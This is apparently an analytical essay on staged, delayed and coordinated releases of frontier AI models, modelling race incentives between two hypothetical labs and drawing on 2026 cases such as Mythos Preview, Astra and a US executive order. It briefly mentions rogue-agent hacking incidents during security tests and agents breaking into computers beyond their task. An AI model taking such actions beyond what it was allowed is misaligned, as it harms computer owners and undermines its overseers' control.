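A *staged release* gives people access in steps. OpenAI staged its text generator GPT-2 by size in 2019, releasing small versions before large ones. In September 2026, it staged Astra by capability, launching the model but limiting its strongest hacking features to a few testers. Anthropic staged Claude Mythos Preview by user group in April 2026, giving it only to organisations that look after important software. Developers can use the time between stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI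 Release* (2023) notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Splitting the harm and the prize

If Alder gains nothing from others' information, the release-timing formula implies that it releases its agent when the residual harm has fallen to hL/(a + h), where h is Birch's hazard rate, L the first-mover premium and a the speed of testing. Now suppose Alder can start with a pilot for a few chosen customers, which carries a share k of the harm and wins Alder a share w of the premium. If Birch releases between the start of the pilot and Alder's full release, Alder loses only the rest of the premium.

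By putting off the pilot, Alder risks losing only wL to Birch. It therefore starts the pilot when

kDe^(−at) = hwL/(a + h)

and opens the agent to everyone else when

(1 − k)De^(−at) = h(1 − w)L/(a + h).

Staging makes sense only if w is larger than k. The two right-hand sides add up to hL/(a + h), which equals the harm Alder would accept in a single release. Staging therefore divides the harm without reducing it, unless the pilot is so safe that Alder would start it today.

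The table uses the same numbers as before: D = 200, L = 100, and a and h both 0.5 a week.

| Plan | Share of harm (k) | Share of premium (w) | First stage | Full release | Harm from first stage | Harm from full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single release | – | – | – | 2.8 weeks | – | 50 |
| Large pilot | 25% | 50% | 1.4 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 25 | 25 |
| Small pilot | 5% | 50% | At once | 4.1 weeks | 10 | 25 |
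| Small pilot, most of the credit | 5% | 90% | At once | 7.3 weeks | 10 | 5 |
| Announcement only | 0% | 50% | At once | 4.2 weeks | 0 | 25 |

With the large pilot, Alder reacts to the lower risk by launching sooner. Its first customers get an agent that has had half as much testing, and total harm is still 50. If the pilot carries only 5% of the harm, Alder starts it today, and total harm falls because Alder cannot start any earlier. Limiting access reduces the harm from launching early, but it also makes launching early more attractive.

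Winning credit early reduces haste. If the small pilot secures 90% of the premium instead of 50%, Alder has less left to lose and tests for 7.3 weeks before its full release instead of 4.1. An announcement can have a similar effect without exposing anyone to the agent. This works only if customers, investors or other scientists reward the first developer to show a result. If they reward the first to sell a product to everyone, the pilot secures almost none of the premium (w is close to zero) and Alder has as much reason to hurry as before.

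Birch also learns from an announcement that such an agent can be built. If Alder's small pilot leads Birch to work harder and Birch's hazard rate doubles, Alder brings its full release forward from 4.1 to 3.5 weeks, and the harm at that stage rises from 25 to 33. If Birch's hazard rate quadruples, the harm at that stage rises to 40. Adding the pilot's harm of 10 brings the total to 50, the same as for a single release.

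Pilot users may also help Alder find faults. If their reports double the speed of testing, Alder can open the agent to everyone after 2.4 weeks, with a harm of only 17.

The harms in the table occur only if Birch has not released first. With a single release, Birch releases first three times out of four, and Alder then finishes its tests safely. Alder's expected harm is therefore 12.5 with a single release. It is slightly higher with the small pilot, at 13.3, because the pilot always goes ahead. An announcement without access lowers Alder's expected harm to 3.1.

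Birch can stage its release too. A pilot needs less testing than a full release, so both laboratories can be ready for one sooner, and they may race to preempt each other by announcing or starting a pilot first. Staging probably weakens the strict encouragement effect, though, because rivals learn less from a small, private pilot and so have less reason to run trials that Alder could learn from.

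### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first released only a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

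OpenAI also published a technical paper at the start, so other researchers knew that the model worked and roughly how to build it. OpenAI accepted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

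One replication reached the public before OpenAI released its own full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 and noted that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work. They reported results similar to OpenAI's on most standard tests. They said they released it because many others could do the same and because such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

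Connor Leahy's attempt to copy the full-size model was less successful. He trained his version in about a week, as he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, but he concedes in his *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original.

The announcement therefore helped others to follow, but there is no sign that OpenAI hurried in response. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that larger language models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Hugging Face had also adopted staged release for its own models, as had the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington.

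GPT-2's release shows that a developer can stick to a schedule after others have caught up, but not that it would do so with paying customers at stake. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, because it was giving the model away and had received most of the credit in February. The remaining premium was therefore small, which corresponds to a high w and a low L in the formula.

In May, OpenAI did list the likely timing of replication by others among its reasons for releasing the next version. If people can get a similar model elsewhere, withholding one's own protects the public less. This would be a reason to release sooner even for a developer that didn't care about being first, so it is not preemption.

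A developer can also lose control of the later stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run the model. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

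Glasswing let Anthropic claim credit for the model without selling it to everyone. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page account of the model's capabilities, its first for a model that was not on sale. The programme also brought in some business. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It is hard to judge how much of the premium this secured, since a company outside the programme could still become a rival's customer.

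Anthropic may not have fully controlled when it announced the model. Fortune had reported on it less than two weeks earlier, according to SecurityWeek, so competitors already knew something about it. Many partners had also been using it for several weeks.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. It was working "as quickly as we can" towards general access, although it knew of no developer with strong enough safeguards.

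Anthropic was therefore hurrying partly because it expected rivals' releases. Its stated reason was that defenders needed to be ready. A company worried about losing customers might give the same reason, and either motive would lead it to widen early access in much the same way. The two motives would favour different decisions about a full release before the safeguards were ready, which would help Anthropic compete but also help attackers.

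By 6 October, Anthropic had replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. The tiers covered Mythos 5.1, a later version, and Anthropic's other leading models.

### What rivals did after 7 April

OpenAI appeared to respond within a week. On 14 April, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its latest model that refused fewer security requests. It also extended its programme for vetted users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Khaleej Times noted the timing in its headline, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026).

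But OpenAI had started the programme in February (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it described the expansion as preparation for its own more capable models. It may still have brought the expansion forward, but no earlier plan is public. By 22 April, it was also briefing US agencies and starting to vet officials from allied countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

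The larger challenge to Glasswing came around 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On 30 April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest separate tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

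In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely, but Anthropic may have kept some of its lead.

GPT-5.5 followed the Mythos announcement by only 16 days, so the announcement could have affected at most its release date, not the decision to build it. Birch's hazard rate in the formula could likewise already be high before Alder announces anything, in which case the announcement would help Birch little.

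OpenAI continued to pair general releases with special versions for defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that began on 7 May. The company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. On 2 September, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, available only through a programme called Fairwind, while Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, according to Rediff.

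All three companies had therefore staged their releases by user group, but they could still compete over how many users to admit. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasted OpenAI's broad access with Anthropic's much tighter limits. Broader access lets more defenders find and fix flaws, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. In the formula, a company that admits more users to win more of the premium raises both w and k.

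### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues model the choice that Anthropic faced. A laboratory picks a window of early access for defenders, during which attackers have only the previous generation of models. The two sides then race over each software flaw. An attacker must find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work out the flaw from a published repair. A defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. (The delay is realistic: Just Security describes a lag of weeks to months between the release of repairs and their use.)

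In each weekly round, a side's chance of completing its current step depends on its AI model. If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers need 7.1 weeks on average to produce an exploit for a single flaw and defenders need 10.2 weeks to ship a repair, by the paper's estimates. If defenders have early access to Mythos Preview and attackers have only Claude Opus 4.6, attackers need 11.7 weeks, so defenders usually finish first. These estimates leave out exploits based on published repairs.

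Giving both attackers and defenders better models helps defenders little. Landolt and colleagues measure defender welfare in units of one week's damage from attacks on a completely unprotected flaw. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers are limited to Opus 4.6 throughout, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

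The laboratory loses 0.05 for each week that it keeps the model from the public, so a permanent gap would lead to large losses. With two flaws to repair, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 of the 48 weekly rounds. This window improves welfare by 3.48, over 90% of the gain from a permanent gap, and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks.

These durations rest on uncertain inputs. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five expert roles and estimate the weekly success rates from test results. When they varied the estimates to reflect disagreements among the roles, early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. But because one model played all five roles, the estimates may share the same mistakes, which these simulations would not reveal.

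The laboratory in the model also values defenders' welfare as much as its own money. A 24-week window costs it 1.2, so it would prefer that window to an immediate public release only if it gave the 3.48 gain at least about a third of the weight it gives its own money. A more selfish laboratory might choose a shorter window or none.

The model's main limitation is that it represents competitors only through a fixed cost of delay. This cost is 0.05 a week whether a rival is two years or two days from releasing an equally capable system, and no rival ever releases one. The model therefore shows why a head start helps defenders, but not that staged release ends a race. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

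### If a rival releases inside the window

A rival's public release would give attackers an equally capable model and end the defenders' head start. If it came after two weeks, roughly the time between the Mythos announcement and GPT-5.5, attackers in the single-flaw example would need 7.7 weeks on average instead of 7.1, still well under the 10.2 that defenders need. The head start would have to last ten or eleven weeks for the average repair to come before the average exploit.

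A rival's release could also end a 24-week head start early. If rivals take an average of 39 weeks, in the middle of Anthropic's range of six to twelve months, and their hazard rate is constant, there is a 46% chance that one will release before the window closes. The head start would last 18 weeks on average. If rivals take an average of eight weeks, the chance rises to 95% and the average head start falls to less than eight weeks.

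The laboratory would also lose M, whatever part of the first-mover premium early access had not secured. Holding the model back for another week would then cost about 0.05 + hM instead of 0.05. The benefit of the 24-week window averages 0.145 a week, which exceeds this cost only if hM is below 0.095. With an average wait of 39 weeks, M can be as high as 3.7, but with an average wait of eight weeks the limit is 0.76, which is less than the 1.2 that the whole window costs in the original model.

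The limits are approximate because this comparison uses an average, and some weeks of the window matter more than others. But a higher hazard rate clearly shrinks the best window, as a higher weekly cost of delay does in Landolt and colleagues' analysis. The laboratory can keep the window longer by securing more of the premium at the start, since that lowers M. That may be another reason for Anthropic to publicise a model it was not selling.

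A high hazard gives the laboratory a reason to start early access immediately, because defenders need several weeks to benefit, and this haste can help them. It also gives the laboratory a reason to end the early-access window sooner, which leaves defenders less time to repair their software.

GPT-5.5 probably did not end the head start as completely as these calculations assume. The public version had safeguards that OpenAI relaxed only for vetted users, so ordinary attackers may not have been able to use all the ability that AISI measured. A rival with weak safeguards, or one that published its weights, would do more to end the head start.

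### Astra's strongest features

OpenAI had a different problem with Astra, because it wanted to sell the model to ordinary customers as well as security specialists. It launched a version with extra safeguards and gave only a small group of "alpha testers" full access to the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for defenders, once it was satisfied with how the testers used the model.

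Staging by capability can secure a large share of the premium at little risk if the features that most customers want are not the dangerous ones. Astra roughly fits this description, since most people who use a model for writing or office work do not need it to break into computers. In the formula, w is high and k is low, although k is higher than it seems if users can get around the safeguards.

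The same separation makes an earlier launch more attractive. Without it, OpenAI would have had to hold back the whole model until it was safe to offer everyone the hacking features, or accept much more harm at launch. OpenAI still delayed Astra by several weeks, but restricting those features probably made the release both safer and earlier than it would otherwise have been.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), defenders had already met frequent refusals from several companies' models, so OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber for them. If a rival offered a similar model with fewer interruptions, OpenAI could lose customers even after launching first. It would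 then have a reason to loosen Astra's limits before its tests justified it, which would be a form of preemption after launch.

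## Whether delayed release removes the incentive to hurry

In a *delayed release*, a developer withholds a finished system from all outside users for a time, whether by choice, by agreement or by government order. Unlike in a pilot, the developer gains no customers during the delay. How the delay affects the incentive to hurry depends mainly on whether rivals have to wait too.

### When one developer waits

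Suppose Alder has tested its agent as much as it normally would before release, but decides to test for another four weeks. Birch has not promised to wait. If Birch's hazard rate is 0.05 a week, the chance that Birch releases first is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 4), or 18%. If the hazard rate is 0.5 a week, the chance is 86%.

With the same premium and testing speed as in the release-timing formula, the extra wait leaves Alder $10 million worse off at the lower hazard and $37 million worse off at the higher one, even after counting the harm the wait avoids. Alder's motive for preemption is just as strong as before, but it has chosen not to act on it.

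The public may still gain from the delay. Suppose Birch is as careful as Alder, and whichever laboratory comes second tests until little harm remains. At a hazard of 0.05, Alder's extra four weeks cut the expected harm by 71%. At 0.5 they cut it by only 12%, because Birch usually releases an equally risky agent during those weeks. Developers often argue that waiting alone protects nobody, which in this example is nearly true when the race is close but mostly false when it is slow.

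The calculation assumes that Birch doesn't know about the delay. Suppose instead that Alder announces it, Birch believes the announcement, and Birch finishes building its agent that day. At the higher hazard, Birch would otherwise have tested for 2.8 weeks and released with a residual harm of 50. It can now test for almost four weeks and still be first, which cuts the harm to 27. Announcing the delay therefore makes Birch's release safer, but Alder is then certain to lose the premium.

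### When everybody waits

A mandatory delay that binds both laboratories removes the gain from hurrying while it lasts. Suppose Alder and Birch both finish their agents today, and each knows the other has finished. Without a delay, one releases after 1.4 weeks with a residual harm of 100, and the other follows once its agent is safe. If neither may release for four weeks, both can use that time to test without fear of losing the premium.

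When the period ends, however, both release at once, because neither wants to come second. The harm is then 27 per agent, or 54 in total. A three-week rule would give a total of 89, hardly better than the race, because two moderately risky agents would replace one very risky one. An eight-week rule would give a total of 7. A common delay therefore has to be long enough to make up for both releasing when it ends.

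If each developer's waiting period starts when it submits its own system, developers will race to submit first. With a 30-day period, Alder and Birch could each submit an unfinished agent 2.9 weeks before completing it and release on the same date as without the rule. A regulator can prevent this by accepting only finished systems and restarting the waiting period after any major change. It could also end the waiting period when a system passes a test instead of on a fixed date. Developers would then compete to pass the test, which is useful if the test is hard to game.

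A company that delays releasing a model can still use it to develop the next one. According to Fudan University, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May 2026. A company with a strong unreleased model may therefore end the waiting period with a longer lead than it had at the start.

A common delay also stops laboratories from learning from each other's customers. If releases are the main source of information, neither free-riding nor the strict encouragement effect can operate until the delay ends, and by then the laboratories may have learned little about some kinds of risk.

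### What rivals should learn in the meantime

Laboratories that can't release may still publish their findings, and publishing can itself start a rush. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms that can either build a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would speed up the rest of the work.

Suppose that, on average, building with the old technology takes a year, building with the new one takes four months, and finding the new one takes 4.8 months. As long as neither firm has found it, both should keep looking. If Alder learns that Birch has found it, Alder should stop looking and build with the old technology. This gives Alder a 25% chance of finishing first, compared with 23% if it keeps looking. Kim and Poggi call this a *fall-back strategy*. Alder is responding to a past disclosure, but it switches because it now expects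 Birch to finish soon, so its motive is close to preemption.

A firm with the new technology might patent it and license it to its rival, which would help both finish sooner. But it may prefer secrecy, because a rival that knows about the discovery can fall back on the old technology and so will pay less for a licence. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries if the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects those who were using a technology before somebody else patented it. If the prize is moderate, they disclose and license. AI companies compete for very large prizes, so a rule that relied on them to volunteer intermediate results would conflict with their interests.

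An organiser who controls what competitors learn can choose when they learn it. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, considers a two-stage contest in which nobody knows at first whether the first stage is possible. If the organiser announces that one competitor has passed it, the others become more hopeful that the task can be done but less hopeful about winning.

For example, suppose Alder and Birch are equally able, and both stages are equally quick to complete if they are possible. If Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible, it has a 25% chance of winning. If Birch then passes the first stage, Alder learns that the stage is possible but must now complete two stages before Birch completes one, so its chance of winning is still 25%. The news would have raised Alder's chance of winning from 15% to 25% if it had initially put the chance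 that the first stage was possible at 30%, and cut it from 40% to 25% if it had put that chance at 80%.

Bimpikis and colleagues show that an organiser can do best by holding such news back for a while. Early on, competitors are optimistic, and news of a leader would discourage them. After many failures, the same news may give them hope and stop them from giving up. Bimpikis and colleagues call this an "encouragement effect", but it is a response to a rival's past success, whereas in the strict effect Alder would work harder to bring about Birch's future experiments.

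A contest organiser wants as much effort as possible, whereas a safety regulator might want less. If everyone already believes that the goal is within reach, news that one competitor has a large lead could reduce the pressure to hurry by persuading the others to give up. The regulator would have to be sure that the lead was large, because close rivals may cut back on safety when they learn how close they are.

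A leader could also share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology while the leader shares its other discoveries. Its precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to build weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances also contributed to this restraint.

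Sharing knowledge can work where payments would fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. A leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to go on paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. When both the prize for winning and the benefits of ordinary progress are high, the laggard must be close enough to threaten the leader but far enough behind to prefer a deal to racing. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

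### Thirty days for the US government

In June 2026, a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced something like a common delay in the United States. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

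A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The difference is large for a developer that waits while its rivals don't.

| Length of delay | Chance of being overtaken if the rival's hazard rate is 0.05 a week | Chance of being overtaken if it is 0.5 a week |
|---|---|---|
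| 14 days | 10% | 63% |
| 30 days | 19% | 88% |
| 90 days | 47% | Over 99% |

The order does not create a true common delay, because participation is voluntary and it rules out mandatory licensing. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government one day of access and stay within the limit. Each developer chooses when its period starts, so a company that expects a rival's launch can submit its model earlier or allow less time.

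The government has also kept the framework's details secret. Officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, after which *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only participating companies would know the details. The government finalised the framework that month but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be security reasons for this, but secrecy weakens any calming effect, because Alder has less to fear from waiting only if it knows that Birch is waiting too, and for how long.

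OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that review can fit into a commercial schedule. The company began with a limited preview in June and launched the model publicly on 9 July. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month. It is unclear how long either company would have waited without review, so these cases can't show whether review delayed a release.

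Anthropic had much less choice. On 12 June, the White House ordered it to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, which frustrated customers in the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before allowing them back on the market.

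This delay applied only to Anthropic and was imposed after release, so it could not stop OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 in the following weeks, though there is no evidence that OpenAI changed its date to take advantage. Such orders could also affect later releases by any company. A developer that fears losing access to its customers has more to lose from launching too early, which raises D in the formula and lengthens testing.

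### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed work on models they had not yet finished. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

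OpenAI's own policy had required a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company had committed to stopping development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and that it had concluded Astra might have reached that level. This requirement depends on the developer's own model, so it applies whatever rivals are doing.

According to Axios, Anthropic said a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. Anthropic had also stopped outside organisations from testing those models' hacking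 skills.

The two pauses may have overlapped, but the companies had not announced any agreement, and Anthropic disclosed its training pause only at the end of August. A hidden pause can still prevent accidents, but if OpenAI didn't know about this one, it had no reason to think that Anthropic's next model would come later.

These pauses were still useful in a way that the argument about waiting alone doesn't cover. The summer's incidents happened during security tests, some of them in outside organisations' test environments, not while customers were using the models. Stopping a dangerous test at OpenAI prevents an accident there, even if Anthropic carries on. A pause can also give engineers time to find faults. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. But the freeze did not prevent the later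 incidents, which Anthropic thinks may partly reflect flaws it had missed.

A company that pauses may also offset some of its losses by gaining a reputation for caution, but only as long as investors and governments value that reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers. Both were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to reassure governments about risk and investors about growth.

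More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September, so neither the letter nor the pauses had led to a joint halt in releases.

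### When a rival's release becomes permission

Some safety policies make a company's restraint depend on its competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

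OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default and can relax them if a rival's release gives it grounds to, while Anthropic adopts the stricter measures only once rivals have done so. Either way, one careless developer can lower the standard for others. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements because of a rival, a third company with a similar clause might then cite OpenAI's decision to justify relaxing its own. The duty to confirm that the risk has changed, and to say so publicly, makes such a chain less likely but doesn't rule it out.

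In December 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says the model was unlikely to be dangerous, but warns that such conduct strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners. They might reason that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, one more makes little difference.

Whether a second unprotected model makes little difference depends on the type of harm. Suppose the first would let criminals do $100 million of damage, and the second would add only $5 million because they could already use the first. Withholding the second model then protects few people, and the case for relaxing its safeguards is fairly strong. But if the danger is that each company's agents might break into other people's computers by mistake, a second model could add another $100 million of damage,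 which a rival's recklessness would not excuse.

Anthropic also looks beyond the next release when it argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Its policy says that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is hard to test, because any laboratory can believe it is more careful than its rivals. Lawfare points out that if every laboratory believes this, each will conclude it should keep going. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

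An unconditional promise has drawbacks too. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the argument that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. The policy change still disappointed some readers of the earlier promise. In the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that it would be strange for a promise to delay "if needed" to have silently excluded cases where others did not delay.

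Developers could write such clauses more narrowly. A clause might apply only while a rival's system is available, and only to the particular harm that system makes possible. It should not apply to a release that the developer merely expects, because a rumour could then remove the safeguards the clause was meant to protect.

### Deadlines that speed up repairs

An expected disclosure can also make companies more careful. When security researchers find a flaw in software, they often tell its maker privately and promise to publish the details after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Publication without a fix would expose customers to attack and embarrass the maker, so the maker has a reason to fix the flaw before the deadline. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw became public, the maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

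In both settings a company hurries because it expects someone else's disclosure, but a software maker avoids the loss by doing safety work, while an AI developer racing a rival avoids it by skipping safety work. The software deadline is also a known date for a particular fault, so the maker can't escape it by launching something else first.

Regulators could use the same pressure during a delay. Suppose an outside reviewer finds a serious fault in Alder's agent and will publish a warning in 60 days, whether or not Alder has released the agent. Alder gains nothing by releasing before the warning, since customers would soon read it, but it gains a lot by fixing the fault. The threat would be weaker if publishing the fault helped attackers more than users, and a tight deadline could lead Alder to fix the fault poorly.

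The June executive order also called for a clearinghouse that would confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could make early access more useful to the public, since a delay protects software users only if somebody repairs the flaws in the meantime.

### Two rivals keep a secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately and had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and urged others to move quickly to newer standards without these weaknesses.

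In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described two other cryptographic attacks in detail. Those findings did not affect any system in use, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains, so publishing them put fewer people at risk.

The December statement shows that two close rivals can hold back a valuable result at the same time. Each would ordinarily have a reason to publish first and take the scientific credit. The companies shared the credit by announcing the results together, and because they withheld the dates, outsiders could not tell who had won. They presumably kept the dates secret for security reasons, but doing so also removed much of the reward for being first.

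The two companies had an easier task than delaying a product, because neither had to give up a launch, both would have faced severe criticism for publishing an attack, and the government already knew about the findings. Even so, other researchers learned from the announcement that such weaknesses exist, which may lead some to look for them.

The companies also did not agree to stop their cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement suggests that they were continuing, on the grounds that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. They used this argument against pausing alone to defend the research, but not to defend publishing the findings.

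### What a shared delay needs

Outsiders can easily check a promise not to release, because a public launch is hard to hide. They would find it much harder to check whether a company had paused training, submitted a finished model or quietly given a few customers access. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that the time it takes to detect cheating can determine whether restraint lasts, so a development pause needs closer monitoring than a release delay.

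Some of the arrangements needed for a shared delay are now being set up. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met US officials to discuss an AI accord they had signed. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures mainly concern whether models stay within their permitted systems. Auditors with the access to check this could also confirm that a company was keeping to a shared delay, but the reported commitments do not include such a delay.

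The auditor should not necessarily tell rivals everything it sees. Alder needs to know that Birch is complying, but if Alder also learns that Birch will be ready the day after the delay ends, it may prepare to rush too. The auditor would reveal much less by stating only that each company has complied.

A shared delay must also cover the rivals most likely to overtake a developer. Suppose Alder's total hazard of being overtaken is 0.5 a week, of which 0.45 comes from companies that join the agreement and 0.05 from one that doesn't. If Alder delays for four weeks, the agreement cuts its chance of being overtaken in that time from 86% to 18%. A single outsider that is far behind therefore need not ruin the agreement, but one that is close could, and so could a developer that published comparable weights without safeguards. The signatories at the December meeting were all American, so the agreement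 doesn't cover DeepSeek or other Chinese developers.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to postpone their products are restricting what customers can buy, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that it could ban competitive bidding among engineers to protect public safety. This may be why Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective.

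Companies would face less legal risk if each dealt separately with a government agency, as the June order allows, or if they asked Congress for a rule that applied to all of them. An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only systems above a stated level of danger, ended once those systems passed agreed tests, and did not restrict prices or customers. Any exchange of planned release dates should go through an independent body, because competitors could use the dates to coordinate their sales as well as their safety work.
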